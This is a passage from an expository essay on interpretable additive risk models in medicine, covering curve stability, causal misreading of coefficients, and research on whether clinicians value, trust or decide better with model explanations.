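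According to *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017), statisticians proved in 1989 that the curves of a common type of additive model are unique if there is no concurvity. Medical tables rarely come close to meeting that condition. For example, urea nitrogen and creatinine overlap, and the pneumonia table counts asthma twice.

A penalty makes the graphs tidier, but it doesn't identify which of two overlapping features matters. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) demonstrates this with seven artificial features. The outcome depends directly on features 1, 5 and 6, but feature 5 is almost exactly the square of feature 3. A model given features 1, 5 and 6 had an average error of 0.528, and a model given 1, 3 and 6 had 0.539. Each figure varied by about 0.01 between runs, so a researcher could easily have chosen the second model and published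 a curve for feature 3. That curve would be partly right, since feature 3 affects the outcome through feature 5. But if feature 5 were held constant, changing feature 3 would affect the outcome much less than the curve shows. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several good models to compare.

### The set of nearly best models

Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting but plausible accounts of the same event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes Breiman's example of two statisticians who fit different models to the same data and reach different conclusions about nature. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose loss, a measure of prediction error, is within a small margin of the best model's.

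*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) maps the set of additive models that have few steps in their curves and perform almost as well as the best one. For the MIMIC-II intensive-care data, the paper plots 100 versions of each curve, all from models with a loss at most 1% above the lowest. Many versions follow the same trend, but some differ. A trend that appears in nearly all of them deserves more confidence than a bump that appears in a few. However, the 1% margin is a convention. With tens of thousands of patients, a 1% higher loss can be strong statistical evidence against a model, even if its AUC is nearly the same.

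Another way to build the set of models is to retrain one algorithm on resampled data, as *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) does. This shows how much the patterns depend on which patients were sampled, but can miss patterns that depend on the choice of algorithm.

### Nine algorithms on ten datasets

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of algorithm matters. They trained nine kinds of additive model on ten datasets of 457 to 284,807 rows, six of them medical. They repeated the training five times with different splits of the data.

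To test which algorithms produce the right curves, the researchers kept the real features of six datasets but replaced the outcomes with artificial ones, generated by models whose curves they knew. They used five kinds of model as generators for each dataset. They then measured how far each algorithm's curves were from the true ones, and scaled the results so that the best algorithm on each artificial dataset scored 100 and the worst 0. An algorithm's fidelity score for a real dataset is its lowest score across the five generators.

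| Algorithm | How it builds its curves | Average AUC, ten datasets | Average fidelity, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | small trees, each feature in turn | 0.866 | 38.1 |
| XGB | small trees, most useful feature first | 0.866 | 52.2 |
| Spline | smooth curves | 0.865 | 35.1 |
| FLAM | flat steps, with a penalty for jumps | 0.864 | 53.8 |
| EBM-BF | an EBM that takes the most useful feature first | 0.862 | 22.8 |
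| Logistic regression | straight lines | 0.853 | 20.3 |

The top four algorithms differ by only 0.002 in average AUC, but by almost 19 points in fidelity. The fidelity gap is wider on the pneumonia data, where the spline model scored 3.6 and the EBM 40.0, although their AUCs were 0.852 and 0.853. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the curves are right. However, the fidelity scores are relative, so an algorithm that scored badly compared with the others could still have produced curves fairly close to the truth.

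Conflicting curves also appeared in the COMPAS data, which cover 6,172 criminal defendants. The spline model showed a strong effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending and EBM-BF showed none, although their AUCs were nearly equal (0.743 and 0.745). Chang and colleagues warn that an algorithm that relies on a few strong features can move a racial pattern into other features correlated with race, where nobody will notice it. In a hospital, such an algorithm could move the asthma pattern into a column for inhalers. The current EBM software takes mostly "greedy" steps, so its graphs may have more of this weakness than those from the older version in the study.

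In MIMIC-II, the EBM's risk curve dips near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those values. But when they generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. At least two of the three supposed treatment thresholds could therefore come from the algorithm. Researchers who find a jump in a tree-based curve can run the same test by generating outcomes from a smooth version of the curve, retraining the model, and checking whether the jump returns.

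The paper ranks the EBM first, with a total of 12.5 across six criteria (lower is better), ahead of XGB with 13. One criterion gives better scores to algorithms that spread effects over many features. Without it, XGB would rank ahead of the EBM, with 9 against 11.5. Rich Caruana, who helped develop EBMs, co-wrote the paper.

### How far curves move after retraining

Hospitals retrain models as new data arrive, and the curves may change even if the accuracy does not. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, propose a measure of the change:

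distance = √( Σⱼ average over people of [new fⱼ(xⱼ) − old fⱼ(xⱼ)]² )

Pair terms contribute in the same way. Suppose retraining raises the urea nitrogen curve by 0.2 for the sicker half of patients and lowers it by 0.2 for the others, and shifts the creatinine curve by the opposite amounts. No prediction changes, so a hospital that monitored only predictions would miss the shift, but the distance is √(0.04 + 0.04), or 0.28.

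Côté and Côté tested the measure on three car insurance datasets. They trained each model, added more policyholders and trained it again. On the dataset they examine most closely, with 163,212 policyholders, linear models changed least, spline models changed most, and EBMs were in between. The spline and EBM curves changed mainly where data were sparse, such as among very old cars. Many of the EBM's unstable pair terms appeared in only one of the two versions because the program had selected different pairs. Medical data may behave differently, but they are also sparse for very old patients and extreme blood test results.

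A stable curve is not necessarily correct. A straight line moves little between versions partly because it cannot bend, even where the true relationship is curved. Côté and Côté also found that starting the new model from the old one's predictions at least halved the EBM's movement in eight of nine tests, with little loss of accuracy. This spares users confusing changes, but it also makes the two versions more likely to agree, so their agreement does not independently confirm a pattern.

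Error bars have a related weakness, since the usual ones come from resampling and are "only heuristically justified", according to Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*. They change the training so that the model averages its trees instead of adding them up, which lets them prove how the curves vary from sample to sample and calculate confidence intervals. The intervals narrow with the cube root of the number of patients, so halving their width takes eight times as many patients. The proof assumes that the true relationship is additive, that the curves have no jumps and that no feature is an exact copy of another. It covers numerical outcomes such as body weight, but not yes-or-no outcomes such as death. The intervals are therefore least reliable for the patterns that most need checking, such as sudden drops and patterns involving overlapping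 features.

### One model, several kinds of effect

Even a pattern that every good model shares may not show what would happen if someone intervened. Medical papers often describe the patients in Table 1 and list the coefficients of a regression model in Table 2. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) explains why it is a mistake to read all of those coefficients as the same kind of causal effect.

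One example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke. In its causal diagram, arrows run from age to smoking, HIV and stroke, from smoking to HIV and stroke, and from HIV to stroke. The following invented figures are for people of the same age, half of whom smoke.

| | Share who contract HIV | Stroke risk without HIV | Stroke risk with HIV | Overall stroke risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
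| Non-smokers | 10% | 2% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Smokers | 30% | 3% | 7% | 4.2% |

HIV raises the risk of stroke by 4 percentage points in both groups. Comparing everyone with HIV to everyone without it gives 4.3 points, because people with HIV are more likely to smoke. Smoking influences both HIV and stroke, so it exaggerates the link between them, an effect called confounding. Including smoking in the model corrects the estimate to 4 points.

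Smoking raises the risk of stroke by 1.8 percentage points overall, from 2.4% to 4.2%. But a model that includes HIV compares smokers with non-smokers of the same HIV status, so it shows a difference of only 1 point. The other 0.8 points come from the extra HIV infections among smokers. HIV is a mediator, a step on the path from smoking to stroke. The model therefore gives the total effect of HIV but only the direct effect of smoking, although the two coefficients look alike. To estimate the total effect of smoking, a researcher has to fit another model without HIV.

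An unmeasured cause can bias some of a model's estimates and leave others correct. Suppose the study did not record childhood poverty, which makes people more likely to smoke and also raises their risk of stroke in other ways. The estimate for HIV is still correct, because poverty is connected to HIV only through smoking, which is in the model. The estimate for smoking is wrong because it includes some of the harm done by poverty. The estimate for age is also wrong if older people are more likely to smoke, because young smokers are then more likely than old smokers to have grown up poor. Comparing smokers of different ages therefore also means comparing groups with different rates of childhood poverty.

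In the HIV study, at least one coefficient has a clear causal meaning because the researchers chose the other features to suit it. Nobody chooses features this way for a clinical risk model. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out that a single model applies the same adjustments to every feature, although adjusting for a feature may correct one estimate and distort another. The age curve in the pneumonia model compares an 86-year-old with a 45-year-old who has the same urea nitrogen, heart rate and other measurements. Old age probably does some harm by weakening the kidneys and heart, so the curve likely understates how much more dangerous pneumonia is for old people.

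A risk model may also rely on features that the disease causes. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) describes an additive model built from simple cut-offs. In data on a liver disease, the model selected a bilirubin level of at least 5.94 mg/dL as a sign of the most advanced stage. Of the patients at or above that level, 58% were at that stage, compared with 35% of all patients. The failing liver causes the high bilirubin, so a drug that only removed bilirubin would not repair the liver. The cut-off is well above the normal upper limit of 1.2 mg/dL because the algorithm looks for the cut-off with the largest effect. Zhao and Welsch warn against treating such cut-offs as causal or diagnostic thresholds.

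Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, note that people use "risk factor" both for features that identify who needs help and for causes that an intervention could change. A curve learned by a model may therefore identify patients who need help without showing what to do for them. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), a plot of a feature's average effect on predictions has a causal meaning if the model predicts well and the other features are the right ones to adjust for. Deciding whether those features are the right ones requires a causal diagram, which the model does not supply.

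### Could a clear curve do more harm than none?

A serious objection to transparent models is that people who see a smooth, labelled curve readily think of a reason for it, and may then act on that reason. Amann and colleagues mention the risk that clinicians will mistake a model's associations for causes. The team that edited the intensive-care readmission model caught itself making up explanations, even though its members knew they were looking for errors. Tennant (2020) writes in the subtitle of *Table 2 Fallacy*, a set of slides about algorithms, that interpretation "needs more than transparency".

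Some epidemiologists would show fewer of a model's learned patterns. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, advises that in a causal study the coefficients of the adjustment features are "not worth reporting". On that view, most of a risk model's graphs would be better left out.

The usual reply is that people can challenge a pattern only if they can see it, as the pneumonia researchers did with asthma, and that hiding the curves would not remove the pattern from the predictions. This is a good answer for patterns that contradict medical knowledge, but a weaker one for patterns that agree with it, because doctors are less likely to notice when those are wrong. A doctor who saw Model D would probably accept that diabetes medicine lowers the risk of death, although the −1.0 is arbitrary and the data support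 +0.6 equally well.

Leaving the graphs out makes sense in a study of one treatment, where the other coefficients only correct the main estimate. In a model that a hospital will use to make decisions, every curve affects what happens to patients, so it is safer to show the curves and state on each graph that it describes the model's predictions, not the effect of changing the feature.

### Checks that strengthen belief

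A graph that accurately shows what a model learned is enough for finding faults in the model. Publishing a pattern as a finding requires evidence that the pattern is stable, and changing treatment because of it requires evidence about causes.

| Check | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Error bars | chance differences between samples | arbitrary splits between overlapping features |
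| Other kinds of model | quirks of one algorithm | faults and confounding in the shared data |
| Other hospitals | chance and local recording errors | treatment habits that hospitals share |
| Treatment records | treatment explanations with no matching change in care | other differences between treated and untreated patients |
| Natural experiments | most differences between the patients compared | other changes at the same time or the same cut-off |
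| Randomised trials | confounding | effects in patients unlike those in the trial |

Testing a pattern at other hospitals is most informative if they treat patients differently. If asthma is linked to a lower risk of death only where asthmatics go straight to intensive care, the care is the likely reason. If the link appears everywhere, including at hospitals that treat asthmatics like everyone else, something else must explain the pattern.

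In a natural experiment, something other than the patient's condition changes the treatment. A hospital might lower its threshold for a treatment on a particular date, or patients might fall just above or just below a threshold by chance. Suppose that 10% of patients just below a cut-off receive a treatment and 60% of those just above it do, and that the death rate falls from 24% to 20% at the same point. For every 100 patients, 50 more received the treatment and 4 fewer died, so the treatment prevented about 8 deaths per 100 additional patients treated. This estimate assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off, and it applies only to patients near the cut-off whose treatment depended on which side they fell. A risk curve alone shows the drop in deaths, but researchers need treatment records to tell whether it reflects a powerful treatment given to a few more patients or a weak one given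 to many more.

A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence, but only about things that doctors can assign. No trial can randomise age or a history of asthma, so a trial usually tests the treatment that a curve suggests rather than the curve itself. The trials of earlier kidney treatment, for example, tested the treatment suggested by the creatinine pattern.

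## What clinicians value and whether explanations help them

A pattern gets checked only if someone looks at a curve and thinks it is worth questioning, so the case for transparent models depends on assumptions about clinicians as well as models. Clinicians may say they want explanations, trust a model more when it comes with one, and make better decisions as a result. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a doctor can ask for an explanation, feel reassured by it and still follow bad advice.

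### What clinicians ask for

Mingels and Penders (2026) re-examined 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians valued systems that gave them new insights relevant to their own setting, while the developers put performance metrics first. This is some of the most direct interview support for the idea that clinicians want to learn from a model. But these clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about guidance they could act on within their existing routines. An "insight" here might be a warning about one patient nobody had worried about, with no risk curve involved.

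Fourteen critical-care experts in Australia gave a similar account in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations, provided the explanations were clear, plausible and actionable. Their preference for plausible explanations complicates the safety argument, since the asthma pattern was useful precisely because doctors found it implausible.

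Some clinicians want to see a model's general logic. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* describes a study of perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. The perfusionists saw simulated recommendations explained in three formats. They preferred a decision tree to a chart of probabilities or a counterfactual, which shows how a different input would have changed the recommendation. One liked the tree because it "allows me to construct my own decision making as well".

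Patients may prefer different explanations than clinicians do. A news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a study of clinical scenarios in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than the physicians were. The preference for causal and mechanistic explanations is a problem for risk models, because their curves describe associations rather than mechanisms.

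Most clinicians interviewed about software that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, said they did not need to know how an algorithm reached its decision as long as it was highly accurate. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* quotes one who said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less", because there was already too much to take in. Others said their own readings relied partly on instinct, so decisions that could not be fully explained were nothing new in medicine. A few wanted explanations, partly to learn where an algorithm was weak.

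Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the task. A cardiologist who doubts a computer's reading of an ECG can check the trace, but a doctor who doubts a predicted 12% risk of readmission has nothing comparable to check and will not know for a month whether the patient comes back.

### When explanation competes with accuracy

When clinicians have to rank the properties of an AI system, rather than ask for everything they want in an interview, they usually place explanation below proof that the system works. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* reports a national survey in China in which about 2,700 respondents ranked five properties of a drug-prescribing system by importance (1 is the highest rank).

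| Property | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Expediency (saves time, fits the workflow) | 1.9 |
| Vetted efficacy | 2.0 |
| Explainability | 3.5 |
| Governance | 3.7 |
| Transparency | 3.8 |

If physicians ranked the properties at random, each would average 3, so explainability did slightly worse than chance. However, the physicians were ranking *vetted* efficacy, which means more than a high AUC. Nearly half of them (48.2%) said that developers should use data from patients similar to their own. Physicians who ask for this understand that good results on one set of records may not carry over to another, which is one of the concerns behind the argument for examining the patterns a model uncovers.

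A smaller Spanish study, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, combined six interviews with 41 questionnaires. Participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in whether they trusted a system, though with so few participants the ranking is only a rough guide. They still consistently asked for explanations as a tool for their own work. People can want an explanation to help them think about a case without treating it as proof that the model is reliable.

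Choice experiments measure the trade-off more precisely. In a conjoint survey, people choose repeatedly between imaginary systems that differ in several attributes, such as accuracy and explainability, and a statistical model estimates how much each level of each attribute contributes to their choices. Analysts usually report an attribute's importance as its share of the total range:

importance of attribute j = (highest uⱼ − lowest uⱼ) / Σₖ (highest uₖ − lowest uₖ)

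Here uⱼ is the estimated value of a level of attribute j, and the sum runs over all the attributes.

The recent examples concern patients and the public rather than clinicians, and their results conflict. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* summarises a dermatology survey in which explainability had an importance of 26.6%, compared with 20.6% for diagnostic accuracy. Among patients who had used AI before, the figures were 29.5% and 16.0%. But in a study of citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, 86% to 92% of participants preferred the more accurate system to the more explainable one when they had to choose one for healthcare, whereas for criminal justice they preferred the more explainable one.

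Such conflicts may arise partly because, in the formula, importance depends on the range of levels the researchers chose to offer. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.1 to a doctor, and a full explanation is worth 1.0 more than none.

| Accuracy levels on offer | Range for accuracy | Range for explanation | Importance of accuracy | Importance of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
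| 90% to 95% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 33% | 67% |
| 70% to 95% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 71% | 29% |

The doctor's values are the same in both rows, but explanation would appear to matter twice as much as accuracy in one survey and less than half as much in the other. This can happen in practice. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* assumed that no hospital would introduce a system that performed worse than a trained professional, so the lowest level of performance in its survey was that of a professional. The assumption is realistic, but it meant that respondents could not reject a system for being dangerously inaccurate. Such a survey measures how people weigh explanation against further accuracy once a system is already good.

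### Trust in an explained system

Researchers can study trust by asking clinicians to rate written descriptions of imaginary AI systems. If adding an explanation raised trust six times as much as quoting a higher accuracy figure did, that would not necessarily mean clinicians care six times as much about explanation as about accuracy.

That conclusion would be open to the same objection as the conjoint figures. Moving from no explanation to a good one is a large change, while the step between two respectable accuracy figures may be small, so a different pair of accuracy levels could give a different ratio. A quoted figure is also weaker evidence than a proven record. A participant told only that a system is 95% accurate doesn't know who measured the accuracy or in which patients, so an experienced doctor has reason to discount the figure. Doctors can distrust a quoted number and still value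 proven performance. The physicians in China ranked efficacy near the top when the survey specified that somebody had vetted it.

A trust rating also cannot show why people wanted the explanation. Some may have hoped to learn what the model had found, while others may have felt safer with a system that gave reasons. A study would have to include explanations that expose a fault in the system to separate these motives. Clinicians who read explanations for their content should then trust the system less, but those who want reassurance may be satisfied just to have an explanation.

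*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) comes closer to testing this. It compared doctors with students, who served as laypeople in a medical setting, and varied whether an explanation was faithful to the model and whether it agreed with medical knowledge. The students tended to base their trust on a score for faithfulness, since they could not judge the medical content. The doctors based theirs on whether the explanation agreed with what they already knew.

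The doctors' habit of checking explanations against medical knowledge would have worked well for the asthma pattern, which contradicted that knowledge. But doctors who check only for agreement will accept a post hoc explanation that matches the textbook while misdescribing the model. They will also trust a model less when it finds a pattern that is new and true, which is what a researcher hopes for, so they can learn little from it.

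More explanation does not reliably produce more trust either. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), clinicians used four versions of a breast cancer system with different levels of explanation. Compared with the first version, trust in the other three changed by −0.049, +0.059 and −0.145, and no difference was statistically significant. Clinicians reported more trust than before the experiment whichever version they used, so familiarity with a working system seems to have mattered more than the explanations. A systematic review is titled *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024), which allows for effects in both directions.

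An accurate model can fail to help if clinicians do not trust it. Amann and colleagues discuss a system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when the patient seems to be in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of these cases. In a retrospective study, the system alone recognised more of them, and sooner. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without them. They rarely acted adequately on an alert, although they knew how well the system had performed.

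The system gave no reasons for its alerts, and Amann and colleagues think this may have contributed. They also mention a simpler explanation, the number of false alarms. Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls concern a cardiac arrest, and a system detects 85 of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other calls. It will produce 198 false alarms, so only about three in ten alerts will be right. It is sensible for dispatchers to learn from experience to doubt such alerts. The trial did not compare alerts with and without explanations, so it does not show that explanations would have helped.

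### Can doctors read the curves?

Most of this research concerns AI in general, or explanations of single predictions. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested whether doctors can interpret a transparent model, a skill that the argument for such models depends on. They trained an additive model on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They asked twelve doctors at a German university hospital to review eight of the model's 68 graphs, as if deciding whether it was fit for use.

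Four of the eight graphs were single-feature curves and four were heat maps. A team that included two medical experts had chosen them so that half agreed with medical knowledge and half clearly contradicted it. The doctors had no experience with such models, and their only training was a ten-minute video. They read values off each graph and judged whether statements about its shape were true, such as that a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30.

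| Group (four doctors each) | Values read correctly | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Medical specialists | 100% | 89% |
| Doctors with a scientific background | 89% | 82% |
| Residents (doctors in specialist training) | 84% | 78% |
| All twelve | 91% | 83% |

Doctors who guessed at every yes-or-no statement would have got about half right, so a score of 83% is what we would expect if they knew the answer two times in three and guessed the rest. That is respectable after a ten-minute introduction, but it leaves many misreadings, and the doctors typically said they felt "certain" of understanding a graph. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate their ability to read these models. The doctors had no more trouble with graphs that contradicted medical knowledge than with the others, so disagreeing with a curve did not stop them from reading it correctly.

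The doctors also had to say whether they would keep each graph in the model, and they hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10).

The doctors' low agreement may be the most troubling result for the safety argument. The experts who selected the eight graphs thought four of them clearly contradicted medical knowledge. If all twelve doctors had rejected those four and kept the rest, alpha would have been 1. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement and attribute it to different standards. Some doctors kept most graphs and intended to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only what matched their knowledge. This is a reasonable difference of opinion about how to use a model, but it means that whether a dangerous curve survives a review could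 depend on which doctors review it.

The study was small, and the graphs were harder to read than they needed to be. Doctors complained about risks that fluctuated with tiny changes in a measurement, bins too narrow to find with the cursor and heat maps with only a faint signal. The graphs covered both typical values and variability over 48 hours, and those for variability caused the most reading errors. Clinicians seldom think about the standard deviation of a patient's blood pressure. Some features also overlapped. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is, appeared both as a total and as separate components, so readers had to consider several curves together to see its whole effect.

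### What an inspection removed

Two years later, Hegselmann and colleagues carried out a real inspection of their intensive-care readmission model. Two senior physicians and the model's developer spent about three minutes on each of its 85 terms. Before starting, they agreed to look for four faults: unfair differences in care, artifacts of how the hospital recorded data, contradictions of medical knowledge, and curves whose effect nobody could make sense of.

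They found at least one fault in 33 of the terms but removed only the 18 whose faults were clear and affected many patients. Ten of the 18 were impossible to interpret, six showed artifacts and six contradicted medical knowledge, with some terms counted more than once. One rejected curve was for haematocrit, the proportion of the blood that consists of red cells. It raised the predicted risk for patients with a haematocrit between about 25% and 28.5% but lowered it for those just below that range, whereas doctors would expect the risk to keep rising as haematocrit falls. The team kept the age curve, although it had a peak at 60 that nobody could explain.

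They did not flag any of the model's terms for unfair differences in care. This is weak evidence that the model was fair, because automatic feature selection had left out the patient's sex, so a disparity between men and women could have appeared only indirectly, through other measurements.

The terms removed included all five heat maps, even though these were the model's five most important terms. The doctors could read each heat map but couldn't tell what it meant for patients, because they never consider those pairs of measurements together in practice.

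The researchers measure accuracy with both AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which shows how well a model picks out a rare outcome without raising too many false alarms. Random ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.06, because about 6% of the patients returned or died.

| Version of the model | Terms | PR-AUC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature curves only | 80 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
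| With five heat maps added | 85 | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| After the clinicians' removals | 67 | 0.119 | 0.680 |

The final model is more accurate on both measures than the version the team inspected, and Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that the inspection helped it generalise. But the first row shows that dropping the heat maps alone would have restored the AUC. Detecting the harm they did takes only a routine comparison on held-out patients, not a doctor. The other 13 removals did not change the AUC and lowered the PR-AUC from 0.130 to 0.119, a loss that may be noise because each PR-AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.02.

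The clinicians removed 13 suspect curves, apparently with little or no loss of accuracy. This is still useful because the 13 included the outdated clotting curves.

The team found something wrong with most terms, and its members struggled to decide when an oddity justified removing a term. They expected that another team would have chosen differently, as the 2020 results suggest. They also noticed that the less they understood a curve, the more inclined they were to assume that the algorithm had found something real, which means that clinicians who defer to a model in this way are less critical of the parts they can't easily check.

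### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

An explanation improves decisions if it helps a doctor tell good advice from bad. It can also raise accuracy just by making the doctor follow advice more often, as long as most of the advice is right. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, so a doctor who rejects wrong advice is correct. The last two columns show how many of 100 cases the doctor gets right with a good AI system, which is right in 80, and with a biased one, which is right in 30.

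| Explanation | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct with good AI | Correct with biased AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 62 | 42 |
| Persuasive | 90% | 90% | 74 | 34 |
| Informative | 90% | 50% | 82 | 62 |

Persuasive explanations do harm when the system is biased, but a study that tests only a good system would find that they help. Studies therefore need to include bad advice, and many don't. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit in its title, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, and they acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired the participants' performance. This design can't show whether the explanations informed people or just persuaded them.

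In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did include bad advice from the AI. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read vignettes of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician reviewed nine cases, and 226 were randomly assigned to see explanations alongside the AI's predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

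Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided performance when they used a standard AI model with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not make up for the harm. Yet the explanations highlighted irrelevant information that the biased models were using, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

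This is strong evidence against relying on explanations at the bedside to protect patients from a bad model, but weaker evidence against reading risk curves. The study used image-based explanations, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. A doctor who sees a mark over a bone knows where to look but not what the model concluded from it. An additive model would show a labelled curve in which being over 80 raises the predicted probability of pneumonia, which a doctor could dispute more easily. The clinicians in the study also had a patient to diagnose, whereas the team that inspected the readmission model had four hours and no patient waiting. The experiment does not show whether labelled curves and more time would have restored the clinicians' accuracy, and defenders of transparent models should not assume that they would have.

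Other imaging studies suggest the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. Out of 875 readings, the prediction added about 46 correct ones and the explanation about seven more, which is not a statistically significant gain. The conditions came one after another, so some of those seven could be due to practice. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

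Explanations in words have not clearly done better. Digital Health Insights reports a study in which a language model wrote the explanations. Physicians who read them were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, but their confidence better matched whether they were right. This helps because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can order another test or ask a colleague.

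Confidence can also rise without such a benefit. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a system called AICare with nine senior and seven junior clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. The clinicians became significantly more confident in their decisions, but their diagnostic accuracy did not improve significantly. The paper counts it as an advantage that clinicians could separate their confidence from the model's raw accuracy, but this is an advantage only if they became more confident in the right decisions, which an average increase does not show. With 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. The logs show that senior clinicians checked the system's reasoning more actively than juniors did.

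Experience seems to matter elsewhere too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews clinical research in which explanations made laypeople more inclined to defer to AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. It concludes overall that nearly every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to a model's advice, but does not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

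There is some evidence that clinicians react to explanations in the way the safety argument requires. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians thought aloud while considering AI treatment recommendations. The kind of explanation they saw affected how useful they found the system and how it changed their confidence. The researchers suggest that explanations led clinicians to consider more factors, especially when an explanation conflicted with their own view of the patient. The asthma rule was useful because it created the same kind of conflict. These results describe what the clinicians thought and felt, but don't show whether they chose better treatments.

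Amann and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people who use a simple, transparent model may be less likely to detect its mistakes than people who use a model without explanations, possibly because the transparent model gives them too much information to process. If this is also true of clinicians, showing every curve beside every prediction would be a poor way to make a risk model safer.

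### The record on similar patients

An alternative is to tell doctors how often the model has been right before. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of communicating an AI system's performance. Stating the system's overall accuracy, which the paper describes as the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Showing how the system had performed on similar earlier cases improved them, especially when the system was confident but wrong.

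The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. Gurney and colleagues conclude that people learn when to rely on a system through exposure rather than explanation. They do not say in their summary that the participants were clinicians, so the result may not carry over to doctors, who can check the advice against their own knowledge. Even so, it counts against relying on an overall AUC, which is of little help to someone deciding about one patient, and against assuming that an account of how the model works is the best substitute.

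But checking a model's record on similar patients cannot replace inspecting its patterns, because the record comes from the same data as the test set. In the invented hospital that gives every asthmatic intensive care, Model A predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics, and 5% of them die. A doctor who checked the model's record on earlier asthmatics would find it almost perfect, and would have more reason to send the next asthmatic home. The record shows when a model predicts badly for some group of patients, but not when it predicts well for the wrong reason, which is the error that made the pneumonia model dangerous.

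### How far "as much as accuracy" holds

The evidence does not support the claim that patterns are worth as much as accuracy to doctors who use a model's predictions on the ward. These doctors often ask for explanations, but when they have to rank what they want, they tend to put proof that a system works first. More explanation has not reliably increased their trust. In the experiments on clinicians' decisions, accurate predictions helped more consistently than explanations did, and explanations failed to protect clinicians from a biased model.

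The claim that clinicians value a model's patterns as much as its accuracy is more convincing for those who decide whether a hospital should use the model at all. Hegselmann and colleagues argue for additive models partly on the grounds that clinicians often have no time to verify an explanation during care, so a few of them should check the whole model once, in advance. The clinician who wanted to know less about electrocardiogram software could accept that arrangement. The reviewers would still need to inspect the model's curves even if its AUC were high, because the faults they are looking for may not affect the AUC.

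Nobody has shown that such reviews are reliable. The pneumonia and readmission teams found real faults, but these are successes reported by people who were looking for faults, and nobody has counted the ones other teams missed. The near-zero agreement among the twelve doctors is a reason to expect many.

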